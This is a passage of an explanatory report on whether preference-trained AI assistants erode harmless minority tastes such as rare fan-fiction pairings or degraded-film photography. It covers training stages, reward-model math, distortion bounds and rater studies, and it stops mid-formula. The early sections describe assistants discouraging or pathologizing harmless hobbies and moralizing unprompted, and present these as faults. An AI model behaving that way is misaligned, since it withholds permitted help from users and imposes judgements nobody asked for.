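# Whether preference-trained AI assistants erode harmless minority tastes and subcultures

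## How preference training works, and what eroding a taste would mean

Preference training is the stage at which developers adjust a language model to give answers that raters score higher. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Most raters do not share any given rare taste, such as writing fan fiction or collecting spoiled photographs. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argued in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a model trained on one pooled set of ratings can follow the majority and lose a smaller group's preference. The worry is that assistants make harmless but unusual hobbies, relationships and aesthetics harder to pursue, and that people's tastes narrow as they use them. This worry combines several claims. Each claimed effect could have more than one cause, and evidence for one claim is often poor evidence for another.

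### From base model to assistant

A base model is trained only to continue text, using a very large body of writing. Researchers can't ask it for advice in the ordinary way, but they can start a sentence of advice and see how the model finishes it. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) did this with Tulu 3 8B, an open model whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. After the words "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", the base model continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 tries. After "A well-known web browser is", it continued with Chrome in 10. So a base model already has tastes in the thin sense that it reproduces the preferences of people who write advice.

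Developers then train the base model to imitate good answers to a great many requests. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning, comes before any rater compares answers. The resulting model answers a question, whereas the base model would merely continue the text. The sample answers can also come from other models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that one version of Olmo 3, another open model family, learned from about 2.3 million worked answers written by just two other models.

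Next, the developers draw two or more answers to the same request from a model, and a rater picks the better one. The rater can choose only among those answers, which limits what the model can learn. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared people's preferences, surveyed in several countries, with the answers of language models. It found that the usual ways of drawing candidates produce answers so similar that popular training methods could not learn even common human preferences from the resulting comparisons. For example, a rater who would love a story about two minor characters cannot show that preference if both candidates are about the hero.

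The developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how much raters will like an answer as a single score. Everyone's choices go into the same score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes a weakness of this data, which is that a comparison records which answer the rater preferred but not how strongly. A devotee's choice therefore counts the same as the choice of someone who barely minds.

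In the last step, the model being trained generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A KL penalty limits how far the model drifts from the version it started from. Many developers now take a shortcut called direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Companies rarely do all this only once, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a continuing process in production, in which developers keep revising the preference data, the reward models and the safety policies.

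Some of the feedback in "reinforcement learning from human feedback" now comes from AI models. For Tulu 3, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated answers from a pool of 22 models. For Olmo 3, a language model judged half of the pairs, and in the other half a large model's answer was automatically labelled better than a much smaller model's. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes human data as high in noise and low in bias, and AI data as cheaper, low in noise and high in bias, and adds that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of the two in current leading models. People are still involved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions both workers who do "preference selection" and synthetic data from other models. But where an AI judge supplies the ratings, "what most raters like" may be one model's preferences, which need not match those of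 any group of people.

### What counts as a harmless minority taste

A harmless minority taste is a hobby, a way of living or an aesthetic that few people share and that endangers nobody else. Four cases will do as examples:

- A fan-fiction writer specializes in rare pairings, romances between characters whom hardly any other fans put together.
- A collector looks for degraded analogue photographs, with light leaks, chemical stains and the colour shifts of expired film.
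- A person lives in an open relationship to which all the partners have agreed.
- Someone spends nearly every free evening on lichens.

The fan-fiction writer also belongs to a subculture, a community with its own conventions, language and works. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) describe how Harry Potter fan-fiction writers explore subgenres, relationships and readings of the original books, and draw on conventions that the fandom has built up.

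Whether few people share a taste depends on which population is counted. A pairing of characters that is obscure to the general public may be ordinary on a fan-fiction archive. The relevant population is raters when considering training, and users when considering the size of the loss.

"Harmless" is harder to apply. The definition includes tastes that endanger only the person who has them, so climbing alone without ropes counts as harmless, and an assistant that mentions the danger is hardly eroding a subculture. An absorption in lichens is no cause for concern until the enthusiast stops sleeping or paying the rent. An open relationship is harder to call harmless if one partner does not know about it, and some fan fiction contains kinds of sexual content that developers forbid outright. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic's Claude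 models should behave, tells the model to respect a user's right to decide things "within their own life and purview". It also tells the model to care about the user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and it calls how much latitude to give users a difficult question. Disputed cases are therefore weak tests, since an assistant may be right to be cautious about ropeless climbing but would be wrong to be cautious about expired film.

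### Four claims and one distinction

An assistant *discourages* a taste when it responds to a request for help by giving reasons not to go ahead, or keeps steering the user towards something more usual. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's rules for its models, gives an example of this fault. When a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI counts it as a violation if the reply opens with ethical questions for the user to consider. If moralizing is a mistake with tobacco, it is plainly also a mistake with stained photographs, which are much less harmful.

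To *pathologize* a taste is to treat it as a symptom or a problem to fix, as when a lichen enthusiast asks for an identification key and the assistant gently suggests talking to someone about obsessive interests. Discouragement can be limited to the activity (film photography is expensive and its results are unpredictable), whereas pathologizing judges the person. Askell and colleagues describe one way this might arise. If training taught a model the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics", even when this does not serve the user, the model might generalize to protecting itself ahead of the user. They give this as a reason to prefer judgement to rigid rules, and do not report measuring it.

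An assistant *ignores* a taste when the taste never appears in its answers unless the user brings it up. No single conversation can reveal this, since each answer may be pleasant and useful. It shows only across hundreds of stories, recommendations or pictures, when some of the variety in human tastes is missing.

The remaining claim is that *people's own tastes narrow* as a result. Testing a model can't settle this, because the claim is about people. Their tastes might not narrow even if the other claims were all true, since fan-fiction writers, for example, can still turn to archives and each other. An assistant that never discouraged anyone could also narrow its users' tastes if they drifted towards whatever it suggested first.

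The difference between a default and an explicit request applies to all of these. A default is what the model does when the user has stated no taste, and OpenAI calls it the assistant's "best guess". Users can override some defaults through tone and context alone, and others only with a direct instruction. They cannot override the hard rules, which OpenAI reserves mostly for serious harm and illegality. If someone asks only for photography project ideas, the assistant can reasonably assume they want sharp, well-lit pictures. If they ask for fogged and stained ones and get sharp ones anyway, that is a different and more serious problem. Defaults still matter for the claims about ignoring and narrowing, because people can't request a taste they have never come across.

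### Where the effect could come from

Critics usually attribute the erosion of minority tastes to majority ratings. Chakraborty and colleagues demonstrate this on a small scale with film reviews. The majority in their data wanted positive sentiment and cared little about length, while the minority wanted short texts and cared little about sentiment. A short, positive review would have pleased both groups, but the trained model's reviews were highly positive and did not reflect the preference for concision at all. The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) adds that such losses accumulate, so a user with minority preferences on formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three.

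A rival explanation is the make-up of the training text, both the writing used to train the base model and the sample answers used in instruction tuning. A taste that few people write about, or that people mainly complain about, starts at a disadvantage before anyone rates the model's answers. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) examined supervised fine-tuning meant to bring models closer to the values of particular cultures. The tuning, which used no preference ratings, captured the most prominent values but lost variety. For one persona in the Nigerian setting, the match got worse in every model family, falling from 51.5 to 37.6 in the Qwen models.

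Developers set safety rules, and a filter that enforces them can block a request regardless of what raters would have thought of it. Anthropic acknowledges that the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5.1 will keep blocking some benign or borderline uses, as a tradeoff for a wider safety margin. A hobbyist who reverse-engineers software from old game consoles could run into such a filter.

Product design is easy to forget because users see one assistant, not its separate layers. OpenAI points out that memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement are part of the product, not the model. Memory can help a minority taste, since a user who has mentioned expired film once need not mention it again. A business that builds on a model can also restrict it. Askell and colleagues give the example of the instruction "Don't discuss emotionally difficult topics with people, even if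 requested", which they think Claude should simply follow. A user who asks that business's chatbot about an open relationship will get no help, and might well conclude that the model disapproves.

These causes also overlap. Claude's constitution plays a large part in Claude's training, and in constitutional AI a model judges answers against written principles. A change that appears during preference training may therefore come from one of those principles rather than from anyone's taste.

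### What a study has to compare

To attribute an effect to ratings, a researcher needs to run the same test on the same model before and after each training stage. Parikh did this for brands. Across 102 models, the brand that models recommend differs from the one they name when asked for any example in 26 of 42 product categories. For instance, they name Nike but recommend Brooks, and name Chrome but recommend Firefox. To find which stage produces this difference, Parikh gave three open models a short list of brands at every stage of their training and measured how likely they were to pick each one. Instruction tuning left these probabilities roughly the same as in the base model. DPO then shifted them towards the recommended brand by 24, 11 and 16 percentage points in the three models.

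The picks moved away from market leaders and mostly towards niche and specialist names, which does not fit the simple idea that preference training favours majority tastes. The models did not copy the picks from examples either. In 260,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the better answer named the recommended brand only three times. Parikh suspects that the AI judges caused the change, and Tulu 3 provides some support, since DPO moved its picks by 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends. The timing of the change was not fully consistent, because one of the three models, when it wrote out its answers freely, switched only at the later reinforcement learning stage. Running shoes are also not a subculture, and a move towards niche brands does not add variety when the models all move to the same ones, so someone who likes neither Nike nor Brooks gains nothing.

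Comparing only the base model with the finished assistant would have missed most of this, and it can also mislead about variety. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks, in two versions of Olmo 3 that went through the same sequence of training stages with different data. The version trained on reasoning traces from two models lost 62% of the base model's variety at supervised fine-tuning and 4% at DPO. The version with broader data lost 38% and then 23%. They ended with similar amounts of the variety left, 34% and 38%, so anyone who saw only the end points could have blamed the ratings for both losses. Some of the lost variety was worth losing because it came from wrong answers. On a programming test, only 38% of the drop remained when the researchers looked at correct answers alone. Tastes can't be checked this way,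 because there is no answer key for which photographs are good.

Researchers also have to run each test twice, once with the taste unstated and once with it stated. Parikh's questions included no personal context, so they test only defaults, not how a model responds when a user says she runs ultramarathons in sandals. If the gap closes when the user states her taste, the model can cater to it but doesn't assume it. If the gap remains, the problem is in the model's abilities or in the rules that limit it.

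Claims that assistants ignore a taste also need a human baseline, because no finite set of stories covers everything people write. Yang and colleagues took a reference set of human-written Harry Potter fan-fiction passages and calculated coverage, the share of those passages with a close match among a model's outputs. Coverage averaged 47% over five models and two randomness settings. An equally large sample of other human-written passages reached 89%, so 89% is a fairer benchmark for the models than 100%. All five models were instruction-tuned, and without a comparison to their base versions, the gap could come from the training text, the sample answers or the ratings.

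## Theory: what pooled ratings do to a minority's preference

The mathematics of preference training shows how much of a minority taste the ratings alone could remove, apart from any effects of the training text and safety rules. It combines a model of how raters choose with a formula for the assistant that training would produce if it ran perfectly. How much of the taste survives then depends on how the raters split, what the starting model already tends to write, and how strong the KL penalty is.

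### From an 80/20 split to a trained model

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores. Each answer has a reward r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the gap between the two rewards matters. Suppose users ask for a Harry Potter story. Response A is about Harry, and response B is a romance between two minor characters. If 80% of raters prefer A, the odds are 4 to 1, so the reward gap is ln 4, or about 1.39.

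Training then looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. So β is the price of moving. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, restate the known solution, in which the trained probability of an answer is proportional to

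starting probability × exp(reward / β)

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that DPO has the same optimum if its assumptions about raters hold. With two answers, A and B, and a reward gap of ln 4 in A's favor, training multiplies the odds of A against B by 4 to the power 1/β.

If the starting model writes both stories equally often and β is 1, the trained odds are 4 to 1, the same as the raters' split. If β is 0.1, the exponent is 10 and the odds become 4^10 to 1, or 1,048,576 to 1. The romance then appears about once in a million stories, although the raters' preferences haven't changed.

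Harry's share of the stories after training also depends on the starting model. If it already writes about Harry 95% of the time, the odds are 19 to 1, and the ratings raise them to 76 to 1 even at β = 1, which gives Harry 98.7% of the stories. The table shows his share after training for three starting points.

| Harry's share before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 94.1% | 99.9999% |
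| 95% | 98.7% | 99.7% | over 99.9999% |
| 5% | 17.4% | 45.7% | 99.998% |

In the last row the starting model strongly favours the romance, and at β = 1 it still does after training, even though 80% of the raters prefer otherwise. Whether the ratings or the starting model is mainly responsible for a lost taste therefore depends on β. At β = 1 the ratings multiply the odds against the romance by four, while a starting model that leans 95/5 against it already puts those odds at 19 to 1. At β = 0.1 the ratings multiply the odds by about a million, so the starting point hardly matters.

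According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the model stays close to where it started when β is very large, and as β approaches zero it gives only the highest-scoring answers among those the starting model could produce at all. Because the formula multiplies starting probabilities, it can't introduce a fan-fiction convention that the starting model never writes, however much raters would have liked it.

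### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case where the trained model virtually disregards the minority's answer. They stress that this can happen even with a perfect reward model. If 51% of raters prefer A and training has no KL penalty, the best strategy is to always give A, because it scores slightly higher.

Their main concern, though, is the starting model, because the KL penalty carries its lopsided probabilities into the finished assistant. Replacing the KL divergence with other measures of the same family doesn't remove the problem. To see how lopsided real models are, they compared the probabilities that the starting versions of two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, gave to pairs of answers to the same prompts. One answer in a pair usually got nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences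 between the same answers were much more even.

This is weak evidence that tastes disappear. The probability of a text falls steeply with its length, so a short answer can be vastly more probable than a long one regardless of taste. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is the cause. Countless different stories could also satisfy a taste for rare pairings, so the probability of any one of them is a poor measure of how often the model writes that kind of story.

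Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its answers. If p is the share of stories about Harry, training now maximizes

p × r(A) + (1 − p) × r(B) − p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The first two terms are the average reward and the last two are the entropy. At the maximum the slope is zero, which gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = r(A) − r(B) = ln 4

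So the odds are 4 to 1 and p is 80%, whatever the starting model. This result requires the weight on the entropy bonus to be exactly one, since doubling it would give odds of 2 to 1 and halving it would give 16 to 1.

In practice, the entropy bonus also rewards the model for spreading probability over gibberish, which makes up nearly all possible strings of text, and OPT-1.3B stopped writing natural sentences. Its perplexity, a measure of unpredictability that is usually low for good text, was above 2,300, against about 7 with ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues then limited the bonus to answers to which the starting model assigns a reasonably high probability, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. This version produced readable text, and on their measure its mismatch with the reward model's preferences was smaller than under ordinary RLHF, by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. However,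 answers to which the starting model assigns a low probability keep their old disadvantage, and those could include answers that follow the conventions of a small subculture.

Whether 80/20 is the right target is also debatable. If the assistant can't tell who is asking, an 80/20 mixture gives 68% of users the story they prefer: four fifths of the majority and one fifth of the minority. Writing about Harry every time satisfies 80%. Matching the 80/20 split therefore makes the majority worse off to give the minority one chance in five. That is a good trade when someone asks for ten story ideas and picks one, but not when they want a single answer.

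### What a comparison leaves out

So far, only the number of raters who preferred each answer has mattered. Suppose 80 of 100 raters find the Harry story slightly better, worth 0.1 to each of them on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other 20 love the romance, which is worth 1 to each. In total, the Harry story is worth 8 and the romance 20. If everyone votes for their favourite, the Harry story still wins by 80 to 20, and the data are the same as if all 100 cared equally.

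*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that treats preference training as a kind of voting, explains why more data of the same kind doesn't solve this. Two populations can produce identical comparison results and still differ in which answer would benefit them more overall. A 50/50 result, for instance, could come from people who don't care either way or from two camps with strong opposing tastes. Under some conditions, asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one is enough to tell such populations apart.

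Some developers discard even more. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems reduce the votes on each pair to a single label for the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. With three raters per pair, drawn from a population split 80/20, at least two of them would choose the Harry story about 90% of the time, so the reward model would learn from a 90/10 split instead of 80/20.

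*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. In its hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its mostly well-off customers. The feedback disfavors answers about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the chatbot mentions it less. Most users gain slightly, while poorer students lose information they need to afford college. The reward model can't correct for this because its inputs don't include raters' incomes.

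A rater's instructions, like a rater's tastes, are also hidden context. In one public dataset from Anthropic, raters following different instructions chose either the more helpful answer or the more harmless one, and a reward model trained on both sets isn't given the instruction behind each choice. A cautious reply to a question about an odd hobby could therefore score well because of the instructions, even if the raters had nothing against the hobby.

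### The Borda count, and why bland answers win

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks each answer by its Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers that answer to another candidate. They assumed unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof. At the best fit, the reward model's average predicted win rate for each answer equals the answer's actual average win rate, since otherwise a small change in that answer's score would improve the fit. The predicted win rate always rises with the score, so the answer with the higher actual win rate must also have the higher score.

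This rule differs from counting first choices. Suppose 100 raters compare three photographs: a dramatic studio portrait, a stained print on expired film and a plain snapshot.

- 40 raters like the portrait best, then the snapshot, then the stained print.
- 40 like the stained print best, then the snapshot, then the portrait.
- 20 like the snapshot best and split evenly over which of the others comes second.

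The snapshot beats each rival by 60 to 40, so its Borda count is 60%. The portrait and the stained print tie with each other and lose to the snapshot, so each gets 45%. If the model starts out producing all three equally often and β = 0.1, the trained model would produce the snapshot about 97% of the time, although 80% of the raters would have preferred something else.

The stained print lost because the people who didn't love it ranked it low. Rarity wasn't the cause, since as many people put it first as put the portrait first. Halpern and colleagues report this as the classic criticism of the Borda count, that an answer everyone mildly accepts can beat one that some people love and others dislike. A taste does worst when it is both rare and off-putting to outsiders. A taste that outsiders hardly notice, such as a fondness for stories set in one Yorkshire village, could survive if the stories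 are also good in ways that everyone values.

The Borda count also depends on which answers are compared. Language models tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that adding near-copies can change the scores of all the other answers. A reward can therefore reflect what the model wrote most often when developers collected the comparisons, as well as what raters liked.

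Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if raters gave numerical scores instead, an ordinary least-squares fit would recover each answer's average value to the population. In the earlier example, this would change the result in favour of the romance, provided that people used the scale honestly and in the same way.

### The impossibility argument for a single reward

Chakraborty and colleagues approach the problem by dividing raters into groups. The pooled preference is an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by size, and a single reward model fits that average. They proved that the distance between the pooled reward model and the one that would fit a particular group is at least

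ε × (1 − η) / 4D

Here η is the group's share of the raters, ε measures how much more distinctive its preferences are than those of the other groups, and D is a limit on the size of the numbers the reward model uses to describe an answer. From this, the paper derives a minimum for how far the assistant the group gets falls short of one trained for that group alone. This minimum grows as the group gets smaller or more distinctive, and as β falls.

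Their impossibility result is modest, because no single assistant, whether or not it was trained with RLHF, could be ideal for two groups that want incompatible things from the same request. The bound also depends little on a small group's exact size, rising by less than a quarter as the group's share falls from 20% to 2%. A small group loses out mainly because its preferences are distinctive. The argument does not show that every loss is unavoidable, and the one in their film-review experiment could have been avoided.

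Their test of reward models is more informative about how quickly the damage begins. They had GPT-4 play raters from two groups with different preferences, varied each group's share of the raters, and measured how often the reward model agreed with each group.

| Majority raters per minority rater | Agreement with majority | Agreement with minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
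| 6 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the fall in accuracy occurs as the ratio of majority to minority raters rises from 1:1 to 2:1. Beyond that, the reward model predicts the minority's preferences less accurately than a coin toss would. Most harmless minority tastes are far rarer than one rater in eleven, so if this pattern holds with real people, the reward model would learn little about them from pooled ratings.

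A reward model can also score rare features too low when raters agree, because it has to score every answer with one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that simple reward models can rank B above A even when every rater prefers A. The best overall fit gets the common kinds of comparison right, and may get an uncommon kind wrong to do so.

### How bad the average can get

The results above concern particular answers and groups, whereas *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how well preference training serves users on average. It uses a measure called distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best average value any model could have given users to the average value the trained model gives them. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that, in the worst case, another model could have given users three times as much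 value on average.

The raters in these papers choose with some randomness. The more a rater prefers one answer to the other, the more likely they are to choose it. The papers call the steepness of this relationship β, but this section calls it s to avoid confusion with the KL penalty. Randomness helps a devoted minority, because people who barely care choose almost at random while devotees choose consistently. In the earlier example of 80 mild fans of the Harry story and 20 devotees of the romance, at s = 5 the mild fans choose Harry only 62% of the time and the devotees choose the romance 99% of the time, so the overall result is almost a tie. At s = 10 Harry wins 58% of comparisons, and as s increases further Harry's share approaches 80%.

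Even a tie undervalues the romance, which is worth two and a half times as much in total. Gölz and colleagues base their general lower bound on a similar case, in which a small minority loves one answer, everyone else mildly prefers any of the many others, and every comparison comes out even. No method limited to one comparison per rater can identify that answer except by luck. They prove that every such method has a worst-case distortion of at least about s/2, or 2.53 at s = 5.

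Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It looks for a model whose answers no other permitted model's answers would beat on average, and it does this without the single score. RLHF does worse, and its distortion can grow exponentially with s when the KL penalty restricts how far the model can move.

The exponential case involves three answers: a crowd-pleaser that most people love, a tolerable answer that they slightly like, and a niche answer that only a tiny minority likes. Nearly all the comparisons involve the crowd-pleaser, but the starting model almost never writes it, so training can only choose between the other two. Raters have hardly ever compared those two directly, so each answer's score depends on how it did against the crowd-pleaser. The niche answer did slightly better because its few fans always chose it. Training therefore settles on the niche answer, which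 gives the minority what it wants but does nothing for most users. The most alarming number in this literature is therefore not evidence that RLHF erodes minority tastes.

The case also depends on a large difference between the answers raters compare and those the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which Oko, Ulichney and colleagues presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, answers much of that question. It shares an author, Nika Haghtalab, with the earlier paper and refines that paper more than it contradicts it. Both papers assume that users have different tastes and that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and both measure the average value to users. The newer analysis adds a cap on extreme rewards and a bound, B, on the mismatch between the compared answers and the starting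 model's answers.

| Method and setting | Worst-case distortion | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per rater | at least about s/2 | Gölz and colleagues |
| Nash learning | about s/2 | Gölz and colleagues |
| RLHF, no KL limit | between about s and a multiple of s² | Gölz and colleagues |
| RLHF, KL limit, unlimited mismatch | can grow exponentially with s | Gölz and colleagues |
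| RLHF, capped rewards, mismatch up to B | roughly proportional to s × B | Oko and colleagues |
| RLHF, capped rewards, no mismatch | at most a multiple of s | Oko and colleagues |

The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF doesn't usually break down simply because users differ, and that the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. That seems right for the average user. But developers don't always avoid a mismatch. Tulu 3's developers, for example, collected ratings on answers from many different models.

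### Why a good average doesn't settle the minority's case

Suppose 80% of users get full value from A and none from B, and the other 20% get full value from B and none from A. A model that always gives A provides an average value of 0.8, and no fixed mixture of A and B does better. The model therefore has a distortion of 1, the best possible, even though 20% of its users get no value.

Nash learning, the best method for users on average, can eliminate a minority's preferred answer. Halpern and colleagues note that without a KL penalty, it always gives the answer that beats every other by a majority, if there is one. Ordinary RLHF at β = 1, starting from a model that gives both answers equally often, would still give a 20% minority's preferred answer 20% of the time. So a proof that a method serves users well on average does not rule out the complete loss of a minority taste. *Algorithmic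 Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also separates average outcomes from minority outcomes. It examines the losses of individual participants and groups, while Gölz and colleagues examine the total.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that the guarantee for Nash learning covers the whole population but doesn't extend to groups within it. They also show how much knowing the user's type can matter. If two equally common types of user want opposite answers, every fixed mixture of those answers has an average value of one half, whereas a model that can see the user's type gives everyone full value. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 under their method, which uses group membership, and 1.28 under Nash learning.

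Their guarantee covers only groups that the developer has named beforehand, so a subculture the developer hasn't thought of gets no protection as a group. The guarantee also gets weaker as the number of raters in a group falls. If one person in 10,000 collects stained photographs, a sample of 100,000 raters contains about ten collectors.

### Stated tastes, and the missing value of β

All these losses arise when the prompt doesn't show what the user wants. The reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, so it can take a stated taste into account. If a user asks for a romance between two minor characters, a rater who prefers Harry can still see which answer is the romance. If 95% of raters reward the answer that follows the request, a low β pushes the model towards the romance as strongly as it previously pushed it away. The theory therefore predicts losses mainly in default answers,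 where the user hasn't stated a taste. Losses could still occur where raters mark an answer down because they dislike what the user asked for, or where the user states only part of a taste, such as a collector who mentions expired film but not that she wants the stains left in.

The mathematics also covers some claims about erosion better than others. It explains how an assistant could come to ignore a taste. It predicts discouraging or pathologizing replies only if raters prefer them to helpful ones, and finding out whether they do requires studying raters. It treats people's preferences as fixed, so it can't show whether anyone's tastes narrow.

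The theory also does not establish how large β is in deployed assistants, or how close their training comes to the optimum. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping training early reduces the bias without removing it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* adds that whether the optimum is less varied than human answers depends on the rewards, the starting model and the human answers used for comparison.

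## Studies of raters and of what training does with their disagreement

The theory assumes a split among raters, such as 80 to 20. Ordinary preference data can't show how real raters split, because developers usually collect only a few judgements of each answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgements of each answer for *Artificial Hivemind*.

The Infinity-Chat dataset contains 31,250 human judgements of answers to 50 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as one for a two-sentence advert for a mobile car-detailing business. For each request, 25 people scored each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, giving 18,750 scores, and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of answers, giving 12,500 comparisons.

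Jiang and colleagues found that raters often disagreed. They measured disagreement by the entropy of the verdicts, which is higher when the verdicts are spread more evenly. Entropy was towards the high end for most pairs of answers. For some pairs, the 25 raters split almost evenly among all five verdicts, from "much better" to "much worse".

Not all of this disagreement is taste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists ways in which a rating can fail to express a settled preference: the content may be too routine to engage anyone, or a rater who is unsure may have to answer anyway. Infinity-Chat's raters could call two answers similar, which helps, but the instructions told them to follow their intuition when unsure. A rater with no feelings about car-detailing adverts still had to select an option. To distinguish tastes from arbitrary answers, researchers would have to ask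 the same people twice and see whether they chose the same way.

### How well models predict contested ratings

Jiang and colleagues then compared each answer's average human score with three kinds of model score: how predictable a language model finds the answer's wording, ratings from six reward models, and ratings from AI judges. A correlation of 1 would mean the model and human scores rank the answers identically, and a correlation of 0 would mean they are unrelated.

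| Answers compared | Predictability | Reward models | AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.361 | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| 40% closest in average human score, from the whole pool | 0.149 | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| 40% closest in average human score, within each request | 0.341 | 0.300 | 0.226 |
| 120 most contested, by entropy | 0.170 | 0.292 | 0.287 |
| 30 most contested, by entropy | −0.108 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
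| 120 most contested, by share of raters outside the commonest score | 0.202 | 0.363 | 0.338 |
| 30 most contested, by share of raters outside the commonest score | 0.114 | 0.378 | 0.188 |

They conclude that models match people less well on answers of similar average quality and on answers that divide raters. The evidence for the second finding is weak for reward models, which matter most for training. Reward models' correlation with people's ratings falls below zero under one measure of disagreement but doesn't fall at all under another. Thirty answers is also a small sample, in which chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.19.

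Part of the drop probably occurs because the most contested answers have similar average scores. If 25 raters spread evenly over the scores 1 to 5, the average is close to 3, and no model could predict the small differences that remain between such answers. The same limit applies to answers chosen for their similar averages. The correlations fall steeply when those answers are chosen from the whole pool, which narrows the range of human scores, and much less when they are chosen within each request, where averages can still vary between requests.

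All these comparisons also use the average rating as their target. A reward model that predicted it perfectly would still give a low score to a story that five raters loved and 20 disliked. The study does support a more general worry about variety. Reward models give different scores to answers that people on the whole value equally, and a weak KL penalty lets training magnify those differences. The answer that becomes less likely as a result is not necessarily the one that appeals to fewer people.

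### What people choose when the options differ

Infinity-Chat's raters could judge only what models had written, and the same study found that different models write much the same things. The survey in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gave people a wider choice. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had curated three of the answers, one at each end of a scale of values and one balanced between them. The fourth was an ordinary answer from the model Llama-3.3-70B.

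The main analysis used two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression. The paper illustrates the first scale with a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one.

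In all five countries, people's scores centred on the balanced answers, but a substantial share fell in each of the four combinations of values. The researchers had 21 models answer the same requests freely and used GPT-4o to judge where each answer fell. In English, every model's answers were almost exclusively secular and self-expressive, a combination that covers only 41% of people's scores. Averaged across models, a set of four answers from one model included at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. Increasing the randomness of the models' answers did not reliably help. The lean was milder in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models' answers shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

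The 41% figure depends on some choices in the analysis. People picked from a set of answers designed to vary, while the models' answers were unrestricted. The main analysis also excludes every case in which someone picked the ordinary Llama answer, which removes choices by people who were happy with the default. Each person's score is based on about 14 relevant requests at most, divided between two scales, so some of the spread among people is due to chance, but chance does not explain why all 21 models lean the same way.

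Large parts of every country hold traditional values, so they are not a minority taste in this report's sense. If four drafts usually omit even these values, raters will hardly ever see an answer that suits one person in several thousand. One of the models could write such answers when the researchers asked it for four deliberately different replies, so the gap is mainly in what the models write by default. The survey tested only finished models, so it can't show which stage of training produced the lean.

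### Typicality bias

Training can move a model away from unusual writing even if no rater dislikes it. People tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, an effect long known in psychology. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and measured it in HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters score answers separately for correctness and for helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and fitted the formula

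reward = true usefulness + α × log-probability + noise

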